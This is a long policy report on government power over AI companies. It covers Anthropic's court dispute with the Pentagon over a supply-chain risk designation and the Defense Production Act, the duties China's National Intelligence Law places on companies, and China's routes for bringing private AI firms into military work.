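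Both readings have support in the text. The phrase "any person" is plainly broader than "an adversary", which supports the majority's reading. But under that reading, the definition seems to cover almost any software company that disables a feature or enforces a license. Their main protection would be the secretary's duty to find the exclusion necessary, and the majority reviewed that finding with great deference.

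The two courts disagree less than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower section 3252. The courts were also judging the government's reasons for different actions. Lin had to explain a ban that covered agencies with no role in national security and a boycott that no statute allowed, and a contract dispute does not explain either very well. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only an exclusion from the department's own supply chain. Speech is still hard to separate from the contract dispute, because Amodei refused the contract term and criticized it in the same public statement.

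On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The case was still open in November, so the designation under section 4713 remains in force for now.

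Its practical effect may be wider than its legal effect. After the September decision, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The aircraft maker in the earlier example may decide that keeping Claude in its marketing department is not worth the risk of a mistake. If enough contractors decide the same, Hegseth will get much of the boycott that his own lawyers could not defend.

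### What other AI companies agreed to

Other frontier developers were more willing to work on the Pentagon's terms. Elon Musk's xAI had signed a contract to bring its Grok model into classified systems shortly before the February meeting. Google was still negotiating, and Axios reported that it would have to accept "all lawful purposes", the condition Anthropic had rejected. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

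OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which might mean OpenAI had obtained some protection that Anthropic had not. Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to employees, though he was not a neutral judge because Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI.

The Pentagon seems to have reached these agreements through ordinary buying power. But some employees disagreed with management. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and 38 people working at major AI companies told Lin that the government's measures would discourage open debate about the dangers of AI.

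### The Nvidia report and the response in Congress

In November 2026 Pentagon officials reportedly discussed the DPA again, this time over who should run Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train frontier models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on November 12 over a personal scandal. The board reinstated him 11 days later.

The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and others had discussed threatening to use the DPA to pressure Nvidia's board. One unnamed official said the DPA could force Nvidia to move more of its production to military projects, which would reduce its profits. The Pentagon told Cook (2026), in *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*, that the discussions "never happened" and that Hegseth, Feinberg and Michael had made no such proposal.

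Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Even if the Post's is, officials may have discussed the threat without making it. Trump says he personally persuaded the board to bring Huang back, and the board may also have wanted its founder back for its own reasons.

A threat of this kind would still be more credible than the one against Anthropic. Title I gives nobody the power to choose a company's chief executive, but it clearly allows the government to put military orders for an existing product first. Officials could hurt Nvidia without a novel reading of the Act by placing large rated orders for chips, which would force the company to delay deliveries to its most profitable customers. The rules forbid the government from ordering more than it needs, but a board might not want to spend months arguing about how much that is.

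Nvidia's board said it had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" on whether Huang's return created a security risk. Senator John Curtis, a Republican, asked which officials had given the input and what they had said. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, also demanded an explanation. Senator Pete Ricketts, another Republican, said Huang's return did not excuse the company from answering questions about missing chips. The senators' questions concerned Huang and national security more than the DPA.

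Congress did little to restrain the executive in Anthropic's case. Section 3252 relies on congressional committees to check the secretary, but Hegseth sent them six identical letters that left out the required discussion of milder measures. Lin noted that Congress did not ask for more information. Congress also has not narrowed the power that Hegseth threatened to use. In September it extended the Act without changing Title I, and H.R. 7688, the main bill to renew the Act, would keep the power to place rated orders.

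### Did the threat work?

Anthropic could refuse because the government never turned its threat into an order. Rejecting a contract term broke no law, and nobody faced prosecution for it. Anthropic still lost its place in the department's supply chain because of the refusal, which also frightened its customers and led to more than eight months of litigation in two courts.

This outcome counts against Rozenshtein's view that a credible DPA threat could change a company's behavior even if the government never won in court. Anthropic had dropped most of its usage limits in negotiations before Hegseth raised the Act, and afterwards it publicly refused to drop the last two. Any effect the threat had may have been on the drafts that Michael and Amodei kept exchanging until March 4.

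But the case is a poor test of the general claim. Hegseth made two threats at once, so nobody can say how Anthropic would have responded to the DPA alone. Anthropic was also unusually resistant to pressure. It told the court that giving up these limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it, and few chip makers or cloud companies could say that about a contract term. The known cases probably also overrepresent refusals, because a company that quietly gave in to a similar threat would leave an ordinary contract and no lawsuit.

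The threat was also weak in ways that another might not be. Lawyers doubted that the Act allowed what Hegseth described, and he weakened his own case by saying that he had plenty of other vendors. A demand for priority access to computing time would have had a firm legal basis, and a developer would have had much less reason to expect a court to block the demand.

The next developer to quarrel with the Pentagon may worry more about a designation than about the DPA, since an appeals court has upheld a designation and nobody has tested the DPA in this way. But a designation can only drive a supplier away. In April 2026, weeks after Hegseth had declared Anthropic a risk, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using the company's new Mythos model, and White House officials were discussing further cooperation with Amodei. If the government one day needs a model that no competitor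 can match, and the developer is willing to lose the business, officials would have more reason to try the DPA, because excluding the company would not get them the model.

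## What does China's National Intelligence Law demand of companies, and can they refuse?

China's National Intelligence Law lets intelligence agencies require companies to help them, and it lists no grounds on which a company may refuse. The legislature passed the law on June 27, 2017, and revised it in April 2018. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* describes it as the first official authorization of intelligence work in the People's Republic. Lawyers disagree about how much the law changed, because a Chinese company could hardly have refused to help intelligence officers before 2017 either.

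### What the law provides

Article 5 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) gives intelligence powers to three kinds of agency: the state security organs, the intelligence branches of the police, and military intelligence. The law does not restrict requests for help to ministers or other senior officials, so an officer from a local state security bureau could apparently make one.

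The best-known duty is in Article 7, which requires all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with law, and to protect any intelligence secrets they learn. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require organizations and citizens to give "necessary support, assistance or cooperation", as translated by China Justice Observer, a legal website. Article 12 also lets agencies form cooperative relationships with organizations and entrust work to them, so a frontier AI developer might help an intelligence service under an agreement without receiving an order.

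Other articles give officers more specific powers:

- Article 10 lets agencies use the methods and channels their work requires, both in China and abroad.
- Article 15 allows "technical reconnaissance", which presumably includes wiretaps, after strict approval procedures.
- Article 16 lets officers with the right documents enter restricted places, question people, and examine or take relevant files, materials and articles.
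- Article 17 lets officers requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, and install their own equipment there if necessary. They must return what they took promptly, pay for its use and compensate the owner for any damage.

The law also protects companies on paper. Article 8 requires agencies to respect human rights and protect the lawful rights and interests of individuals and organizations. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or reveal trade secrets. Article 25 entitles companies to compensation for property they lose by helping. Article 27 lets them report officers who break the law and forbids anyone to retaliate against them.

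Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs lawful intelligence work can receive a warning or up to 15 days' detention, and the intelligence agency may recommend that their employer discipline them. Article 29 sets similar penalties for leaking state secrets connected with intelligence work. Offenders can also face prosecution if their conduct is a crime. Neither article provides for fining a company, so the risk falls mainly on its managers and engineers.

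### What the wording leaves open

On a narrow reading of "in accordance with law" in Article 7, a company has to help only where a statute provides for that kind of help, so an order to retrain a model would need a statute that covers retraining. On a broad reading, the phrase means only that the agencies must follow their own rules. Article 14 seems to support the broad reading, because it lets an agency require necessary help without relying on another statute. Even the narrow reading might not protect a company much, since several other Chinese security laws also require assistance.

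The law does not define "support" or "necessary", and in practice the agency presumably decides what it needs. It does not define "intelligence" either. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, contrasts this with Executive Order 12333, the American order on intelligence activities, which contains detailed definitions and prohibitions. Article 2 of the Chinese law ties intelligence work to President Xi Jinping's "overall" concept of national security, which Tanner thinks could cover almost any political, economic or technological issue.

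The law also does not require a written request. Article 14 does not mention documents, and the documents officers need under Article 16 appear to be their own credentials rather than an order addressed to the company. Tanner describes a corporate security specialist's worry that officers could arrive at a firm's Beijing office, show their badges and demand technical help. A company that received only a spoken request would have no written order to show a court or its own lawyers.

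Unpublished rules may fill some of these gaps. Several of the law's articles refer to "relevant state regulations", and Tanner warned that officials might circulate any implementing rules only internally. Such rules could limit what officers may ask for, but a company would have difficulty relying on rules it cannot read.

The table applies the law's wording to four things that officers might want from a Chinese frontier developer.

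| Request | Closest provision | What the company might argue |
|---|---|---|
| One user's conversations with the model | Article 16, on examining and taking files | The officers lack the right documents |
| A month of computing time | Article 14, or Article 17 on requisition | Article 17 does not mention computers |
| A copy of the model weights | Article 14 or Article 16 | The weights are a product, not a file relevant to an inquiry |
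| A model retrained to break into foreign networks | Article 14 | Building a new tool goes beyond necessary support |

The company has its weakest case for refusing to hand over the user's conversations, because Article 16 directly covers taking records. It has a better argument against retraining a model, but only if someone other than the agency can enforce limits on "necessary support". Article 17 suits vans and offices better than model weights, because a company that gets its weights back cannot know whether the agency kept a copy.

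### Does the law require help with spying?

Tanner argues that the law moved companies from a defensive duty toward an offensive one. The Counter-Espionage Law of 2014 required enterprises and other institutions to prevent and stop espionage against China, so a developer had to report a foreign spy in its office. The 2017 law requires organizations to help the agencies gather intelligence, so a developer might now have to help Chinese officers look for secrets in another organization's office.

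Other readers consider the law mainly defensive. Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University wrote in the *Financial Times* that Article 7 does not authorize pre-emptive spying. Jeremy Daum, in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (2024), relies on Article 11, which requires the information that agencies collect to concern conduct that endangers China's security or interests and involves foreign groups. The purpose must be to prevent, stop or punish that conduct. Daum therefore doubts that the drafters meant Article 7 to make companies actively help collect information.

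Article 11 supports this reading, but it does not bar agencies from collecting other information. Article 2 also tasks them with informing major national decisions and protecting economic development. Even a defensive purpose could justify a wide range of collection. For example, if a foreign government were secretly trying to slow Chinese chip-making, a Chinese agency could break into that government's computers to learn about the plan and say it was collecting information on a threat, as Article 11 allows. The foreign government would call this offensive espionage. Tanner's reading therefore seems closer to the wording as a whole, though nobody outside the Chinese government knows how the agencies interpret it.

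The drafting history is also ambiguous. A May 2017 draft listed enterprises among those required to assist, but the final law refers only to "organizations" and citizens. Tanner thinks the drafters had to soften their demands, though officers could still approach a company's staff as citizens. In *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, Carlsson (2025) interprets the change as deliberate, meant to cover every type of organization. Carlsson's reading is easier to defend because a company is an organization in the ordinary sense of the word.

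### Huawei's case that it could refuse

Most of the public debate about the law has been about Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, which several governments considered banning from their 5G networks in 2018 and 2019. Huawei now matters for AI as well. In April 2026 the Washington think tank FDD (2026) described it as a key domestic provider of computing power for Chinese AI.

In May 2018 Huawei gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, a 37-page opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. The firm argued that no Chinese law empowers the authorities to demand a backdoor, a way into a network that is hidden from its users. It also argued that agents may not force companies to act against their own legitimate interests, and that the intelligence law does not bind Huawei's subsidiaries and employees abroad.

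The National Intelligence Law does not mention backdoors, but it could still cover them because it requires "support" without listing its forms. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, quoted Lester Ross, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale in Beijing, who called the argument about backdoors "disingenuous" because it avoids the question of how Huawei must cooperate. Zhong Lun replied that the law does not compel "malicious activities", which would also violate the privacy protected by China's constitution. However, officers could say that work they consider necessary for national security is not malicious.

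Huawei has sometimes made a broader claim than its lawyers did. Its cybersecurity chief, John Suffolk, told the British parliament that no Chinese law obliged the company to work with the government on anything, according to the South China Morning Post's *Huawei not bound by Chinese spy laws*. His statement is hard to reconcile with Article 7 or with the government's account. In March 2019 Zhang Yesui, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, accepted that organizations had to assist intelligence work, but insisted that China asks its companies to obey local laws abroad.

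The reviews of Huawei's opinion were less independent than the company's publicity suggested. The London law firm Clifford Chance found the analysis sound but was not authorized to advise on Chinese law. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* reports that the firm's review carried a disclaimer against treating it as a legal opinion on Chinese law. Sinopsis also points out that Zhong Lun's managing partner was a deputy Party secretary.

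Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, made a more basic objection. He told Reynolds, in *US Legal Expert*, that Chinese courts "are an arm of the state" and do not check its power. In his view, Huawei's lawyers might be right about the letter of the law, but a company can rely on legal limits only if an independent body enforces them. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020) quotes Jerome Cohen of New York University, who said there was "no way Huawei can resist any order" from the government or the Communist Party.

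Not every American scholar agreed. Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania submitted a statement that largely supported Huawei, as Clarke acknowledged in a post reproduced in *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call*. Huawei also commissioned a rebuttal that called Clarke's interpretation "misguided, and unsupported by evidence". But the expert Huawei relied on before the FCC conceded that his view was purely legal and left out political realities, and Clarke and Cohen's claim was mainly about those realities.

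The FCC had a reason to read the law broadly, since it had already proposed to bar the use of federal subsidies for Huawei equipment. It argued that any resistance by the company would probably be futile. That conclusion is better supported than the FCC's reading of particular articles. The FCC relied on a 2019 analysis by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, which interpreted an English translation and did not apply Chinese rules of interpretation. It also cites Article 11 for the provision on intelligence work abroad, which is in Article 10.

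Evidence about whether anyone had asked Huawei to install a backdoor doesn't settle whether it could refuse. In The Christian Science Monitor's *US likely exaggerated Huawei threat, security experts say*, Priscilla Moriuchi, a former National Security Agency official, said that she and her colleagues had searched for backdoors created by Chinese intelligence and never found any. She put the risk at almost zero because discovery would expose Huawei's complicity. That reasoning applies less to a frontier developer's user records or model weights, because officers could copy them inside China without changing anything a foreign customer might inspect.

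Daum starts from nearly the opposite position to Clarke's but reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks Article 7 has no enforcement mechanism of its own, because the penalties apply to people who obstruct intelligence work, not to those who merely decline to help. But he accepts that a company would struggle to refuse a direct request from the security services. Carlsson agrees that refusing is difficult because of the Party's power and custom, and that the law mostly confirmed an existing practice. If they are right, repealing Article 7 would not make a Chinese developer much freer to refuse.

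Daum's distinction between obstructing and declining is weaker in counter-espionage cases. The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China’s intelligence and counter-espionage laws* quotes a rule that treats a company's refusal to assist state security officers, when it has a legal duty to do so, as showing an intention to obstruct them. The rule covers only counter-espionage work and predates the 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law. Still, officials might interpret "obstruct" similarly in the intelligence law, which does not define the word.

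### Does the duty extend abroad?

Article 10 lets agencies work abroad, but this does not by itself mean that a foreign subsidiary must help them. Oxford Law Blogs' *The National Security Risks Over Huawei and its 5G Network* (2019) argues that the law cannot, in theory, apply to Huawei's investments outside China, though governments worry that it might in practice. Carlsson thinks the law can cover the foreign subsidiaries of a Chinese parent. She argues that it also covers a foreign company's Chinese branch, but not the branch's parent abroad.

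Clarke thinks the location of a wholly owned subsidiary makes little difference, because Chinese authorities can give an order to the parent, which controls the subsidiary. Carlsson adds that a parent could replace the subsidiary's managers with Chinese citizens, who have a personal duty to cooperate wherever they live.

The location of the people who control access to data matters at least as much as the location of the servers. Suppose a Chinese developer stores European customers' conversations in a Frankfurt data center owned by its German subsidiary. If engineers in Hangzhou can log in to those servers, intelligence officers can ask them for the records without contacting the subsidiary. German and European law might forbid the transfer, but the engineers and the officers are all in China. If only German staff can log in, the parent has to order them to send the records, and they can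 refuse, tell a regulator or resign.

The same holds for model weights. A developer that had released its weights publicly would have no secret weights to hand over, though officers might still want its chips, user records or engineers' time.

### The companion laws

Other Chinese laws give officers more specific grounds for some requests. An agency can often find a duty to assist in one of them, which makes the narrow reading of "in accordance with law" less useful to companies.

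The National Security Law of 2015 requires organizations to give state security, police and relevant military organs "necessary support and assistance" (China Justice Observer's translation), provide facilities for state security work, and keep state secrets. These duties are as general as those in the intelligence law, and they show that Article 7 was not entirely new in 2017.

The Counter-Espionage Law is firmer. The 2014 version already required organizations to give investigators honest information about espionage and stated that they "may not refuse", in China Justice Observer's translation. The 2023 revision widened the definition of espionage, which now covers stealing or illegally providing documents, data, materials or articles related to national security, even if they are not state secrets (China Daily, *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China*, 2023). Investigators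 can therefore demand information in more cases. NCSC (2023), the American government's counterintelligence center, warned that China's security laws gave officials wider legal grounds for accessing data held by American firms in China and might compel those firms' Chinese employees to help.

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, may provide the clearest basis for demanding model weights. It defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which seems to cover weights. Article 35 requires organizations to cooperate when police or state security organs need data to protect national security or investigate crimes, though officers must first go through strict approval procedures. Under Article 48, a company that refuses can be fined up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), and the people responsible up to 100,000 yuan. A large developer could easily pay the fine,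 so it would probably worry more about retaliation from the security ministry.

The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires companies that run networks to give technical support to police and state security organs. Tanner thought it could burden companies more than the intelligence law because it gave officials more specific authority over corporate networks, including access to proprietary code. Amendments that took effect on January 1, 2026 added an article on AI. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development* (2025) reports that the article promises more support for foundational research, among other priorities. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* explains that lawmakers wanted to encourage innovation, strengthen infrastructure and prevent risks. The new article seems to add no duty to help intelligence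 agencies, but AI companies that run networks must already give technical support to police and state security organs.

Officers can therefore choose among several statutes, and a company may not always know which one they are using. The company also cannot refuse a request just because the intelligence law does not cover it. An order under military or mobilization law would rest on separate powers.

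### Could a court stop a request?

The intelligence law provides for complaints but not for lawsuits. Tanner notes that companies may be limited to complaining to the intelligence agencies themselves, and that the law has no procedure for suspending an improper request while someone examines it. A complaint might help if a local officer were demanding bribes, but it seems much less useful if the officer is carrying out the agency's wishes.

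Huawei's rebuttal to Clarke relied instead on the Administrative Litigation Law, which some translators call the Administrative Procedure Law. It lets companies sue government bodies over acts that infringe their lawful rights, and the rebuttal cited a public directory of millions of such cases. Chinese companies win some of these lawsuits, but a win over a tax bill or a building permit is weak evidence that a judge would overrule the Ministry of State Security.

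Article 13 of the law also bars courts from hearing challenges to acts of state in fields such as national defense and foreign affairs, or to decisions that another statute makes final. The Supreme People's Court excludes from review acts that police and state security organs carry out under the express authority of the Criminal Procedure Law. A request under the intelligence law does not automatically fall into any of these categories, so Huawei's lawyers had a reasonable textual argument that a company could sue.

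Suppose a state security bureau demands a developer's weights and the developer goes to court:

1. The court has to accept the case. The bureau could argue that its request was an act of state or part of a criminal investigation. If the request came from military intelligence, the developer would also have to show that a military unit counts as an administrative body, which seems unlikely.
2. The developer has to prove what the bureau asked for, which may be difficult if officers made the request orally.
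3. The request normally stays in force during the lawsuit. Under Article 56 a judge can suspend it to prevent damage that nobody could repair, but only if the suspension would not harm the national or public interest.
4. If the case involves state secrets, the court hears it in private, so the developer cannot count on public support.
5. The judge has to decide whether the help was "necessary", with no statutory definition and strong reasons to accept the bureau's view.

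The greatest obstacle to challenging a request in court is probably that judges are not independent of the Party. The FCC quotes Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, as saying that Chinese courts must resist Western ideas such as "judicial independence". Judges must support the Party's leadership, and local governments control the courts' budgets. A judge could still find that a junior officer had broken procedure, but it is hard to imagine a judge blocking a request that senior Party leaders wanted.

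No company seems to have publicly tested Huawei's claim about judicial relief. A partner at a Chinese law firm told Yang in 2019 that there was "no such case in China and no previous experience" of a company refusing, and concluded that China had no litigation path of this kind. That account is compatible with the view of a Zhong Lun spokesperson, who thought it normal that courts had published no precedent, because such cases are rare.

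### Have technology companies resisted in practice?

Yang found no public example of a company resisting such a request, other than by leaving China. Yahoo gave the authorities information about the emails of the journalist Shi Tao, whom a court sentenced to ten years in prison in 2005. Google closed its Chinese search engine in 2010 after pressure to censor its results, which is different from a demand for intelligence. The FCC observes that a company headquartered in China probably could not have done the same.

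Companies have sometimes delayed complying with demands from business regulators. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and Tencent were refusing to give customers' loan data to a credit agency backed by the central bank. Two years later, after regulators had stopped the stock market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant and ordered it to restructure, Ant's consumer credit service began sending data to the central bank's own system. The companies could bargain for a while because they were very large and officials disagreed about how to regulate online lending. A single developer would probably have less time to bargain if an intelligence agency asked for its model weights.

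The government also has many ways to punish a resisting company without citing the intelligence law. It can withhold subsidies, contracts and licenses, or apply pressure through the Party committee inside the company. The Strategist's *Much ado about Huawei (part 2)* quotes a warning that companies which go their own way will find things "more painful than in the past". Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong, told Yang that a company that refused would face consequences "be they legal or more sinister".

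A company may instead comply slowly or as little as possible. It could hand over one user's records and claim that it cannot extract the rest, or supply computing time but say that its engineers are too busy to retrain a model. Officers with limited technical knowledge might accept these explanations. Outsiders would rarely hear about this, so the lack of public refusals does not prove that companies do everything the agencies want.

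Managers may not get the chance to refuse. A 2012 congressional report that the FCC cites warned that Chinese intelligence services could recruit technicians or middle managers without involving a company's leaders. At a frontier developer, they might need to recruit only one engineer with access to the weights. The engineer has the same duty under Article 7 as the company and may have more to fear from 15 days in detention.

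### How much is known about AI companies?

There appears to be no public evidence that officials have used the National Intelligence Law to make an AI company hand over weights, retrain a model or supply user records. American policy documents often rely on the law's broad wording. FDD (2026) told American officials in July that the law requires Chinese firms to cooperate with the security services. The law's text does impose that duty, but it does not show that officers have used it at DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other developer.

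The lack of evidence is also weak reassurance. Officers can rely on another statute or on informal pressure, and companies have reason to stay quiet because the law's reputation already drives away foreign customers. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece that takes a very broad view of Article 7, argues that the law made foreign targets of Chinese espionage more suspicious of Chinese companies. If officers had asked a developer for its model weights last year, its staff could have been detained for revealing the request, and outsiders would probably not know about it.

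## How does China draw private AI companies into military work?

Companies bid for and are paid to do most of the military AI work that outsiders can trace in China. The government encourages this work through its military-civil fusion strategy, but no statute underlies the strategy, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. The power to compel a company to serve the armed forces comes mainly from the National Defense Mobilization Law, the closest Chinese counterpart to the Defense Production Act (DPA). China's legislature rewrote the mobilization law in August 2026, but the law's strongest powers still depend on a decision to mobilize.

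### From civil-military integration to fusion

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced civil-military integration, a policy that encouraged state arms makers to help the civilian economy by producing civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the term "military-civil fusion" in 2007, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Xi Jinping also wants private companies and universities to help China's military catch up with that of the United States.

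Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015. In January 2017 the Communist Party's Politburo created a central commission, led by Xi, to direct it. The strategy needed a senior sponsor because ministries, provinces and the armed forces all had to change how they bought and shared technology, and none of them could give orders to the others. The commission could settle disputes among officials, but it could not create legal duties for private companies because it was not a legislature.

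Chinese officials now use the phrase "military-civil fusion" less often in public. McFaul and colleagues consider the reasons unclear and think the goals have stayed the same. One likely reason is that the label invited U.S. restrictions. In May 2020, President Trump suspended entry for many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that supported the strategy, and a company that advertised its part in the strategy risked similar treatment.

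Chinese documents often use the phrase "integrated national strategic system" instead of "military-civil fusion". Article 4 of the revised Mobilization Law uses this wording, in the text published by the Party website 党建网 as *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026). Counting how often officials say "fusion" is therefore a poor way to judge whether the policy continues.

### Selling AI to the military

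Chinese military units publish requests for goods and services, and companies compete for the contracts. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of these requests from 2023 and 2024. The military wanted AI for every domain of warfare, including systems that help commanders make decisions, tools that improve sensors, and algorithms that combine data from several sources.

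To find out who won such work, McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the military published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find the notices and extract the winners and prices, then checked a sample by hand. The notices named 3,789 bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers grouped subsidiaries with their parent companies and looked more closely at the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts.

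Eleven of the fifteen most successful individual organizations were still state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defense sector. Among the state-owned companies, the electronics group CETC, the aerospace group CASC and the arms maker NORINCO won the most contracts.

But nearly three-quarters of the 338 organizations were companies that reported no state ownership. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. About two-thirds of these companies began after 2010, and their websites often advertise technology with both civilian and military uses.

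The three-quarters figure for private companies is a share of organizations, not of contracts or money. The 764 contracts equal about 27% of all the notices, though the true figure may be higher because the study did not classify companies that won only once. Companies also described their own ownership, and McFaul and colleagues expect that many have indirect or hidden ties to the state. The data excludes classified contracts, and the older state suppliers may have a larger share of those.

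The contracts were mostly small. The 2,090 notices that gave a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each, which is a tiny fraction of the value of Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon. The category also includes autonomous vehicles, virtual reality and logistics systems, so a company that won a contract may never have trained a large model.

Even a small contract can be worth winning, because a successful supplier may be invited to bid for military work that is not advertised, where margins can be higher than in the crowded civilian market. Registered suppliers can also receive subsidies, and the military connection may improve their reputation. More than 2,200 bidders won nothing in the two years, which is more than the number that won contracts.

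The military published 1,039 of these notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about a fifth. McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether fusion policy had caused the private companies' success. Some of the companies may simply have had better products.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei

DeepSeek's models have spread through Chinese military research and procurement. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found that private companies had won more of the military's DeepSeek-related contracts than state-owned ones. It also found that military institutions were discussing further uses in their research and had started some pilot projects.

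DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so a contractor could download a model, adapt it to sort drone footage, and sell the result to an air force unit without telling DeepSeek. A military contract for a DeepSeek tool therefore does not show that DeepSeek itself worked for the military. In such a case, the military would not need to compel DeepSeek, which would have no practical way to refuse.

In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly" supported Chinese military and intelligence operations and would probably continue. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions. If the official was right, DeepSeek cooperated voluntarily rather than because of an order under the National Intelligence Law.

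In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba helped the Chinese military with operations against American targets. Alibaba called the allegations false. When the Pentagon considered listing it as a Chinese military company, the company said it was not part of any military-civil fusion strategy. The intelligence behind the memo is not public, so outsiders have little evidence to weigh against Alibaba's denial.

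The evidence about hardware is better. A Reuters review of procurement notices and patents, published by BusinessWorld, found that organizations linked to the military wanted and used Huawei's AI chips. Sunny Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, examined several hundred tenders over six months of 2025 and said the military was hiring more contractors that claimed to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters could not confirm this. The contractors' claims may also be partly marketing, since Beijing was publicly pressing companies to buy Chinese technology at the time.

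### Funds, laboratories, Party committees and small shares

The state also invests in companies whose products it may need. The largest example in AI hardware is the national chip fund, which began in 2014 and raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its third phase in 2024. It helps chip makers expand, and developers who cannot buy the best American chips depend on those makers. A company can turn the money down, as it can a loan under Title III of the DPA, though refusing may be harder when competitors accept.

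Joint laboratories bring civilian engineers into military projects while they keep their jobs. In 2018 the search company Baidu and an institute of CETC set up a joint laboratory for command-and-control technology. Such a laboratory can give the military access to people who would never join a state institute, and give the company data and a customer. McFaul and colleagues found that some universities with no well-documented links to the defense sector had also bid for and won contracts with clear military uses.

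Party committees operate inside companies. The Party's constitution calls for a Party organization wherever three or more members work, and China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for the organization's activities. The committee leads on major decisions in a state-owned company, but in a private one it has the weaker formal role of promoting Party policy and seeing that the company obeys the law.

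A committee's informal influence is harder to judge. If a military institute wanted a developer's help with a targeting system, an official could mention it to the committee's secretary, who may also be a senior manager, and the project could start without a written order. Refusing would break no law, but it might hurt the manager's Party career or the company's chances of getting a license. This would be pressure rather than compulsion, and outsiders would find almost no evidence of it.

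The state sometimes buys a very small stake in a private company that carries special rights, often called a golden share. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors, while an ordinary investor with 1% would have almost no say. Officials have mostly used these stakes to supervise online content, and there appears to be no public case of such a director pushing an AI company into military work. But a director would hear early about a plan to move a research team abroad or refuse a government customer.

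### Keeping people and companies in China

Chinese authorities have been more openly coercive when AI companies or their staff might leave. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. The officials worried that travelers might reveal confidential information or be detained by American authorities. *The Information* reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand in their passports. It is unclear whether the government or the company imposed the rule.

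The state went further with Manus, a maker of AI agents whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy the company in December 2025, and China's Commerce Ministry announced a review the next month. Authorities then reportedly barred two founders from leaving China, and in April 2026 the government ordered the parties to undo the deal.

Like the American export restrictions on Anthropic's newest models, these measures only prohibit certain actions and do not force anyone to work for the military. But they strengthen the state's position in later negotiations, because a founder who cannot emigrate or sell to a foreign buyer has fewer alternatives when a Chinese military customer approaches.

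### When can the state mobilize?

China's legislature passed the National Defense Mobilization Law in February 2010 and revised it on August 28, 2026. The new version, which took effect on October 1, has 14 chapters and 82 articles, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). The law defines mobilization as the measures the state uses to move quickly from peace to war and to turn economic and social strength into military strength.

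Normally, the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, propose mobilization. The legislature's Standing Committee decides whether to mobilize all or part of the country, and the president issues the order. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the State Council and the Commission can take the necessary measures before the Standing Committee decides, reporting to it at the same time.

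The law allows mobilization in response to threats to China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests". Kwiatkowski, in *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia*, points out that "development interests" is new to this law and undefined. The term could cover sanctions or export controls, so American limits on the sale of AI chips to China might count as a reason to mobilize, at least in theory.

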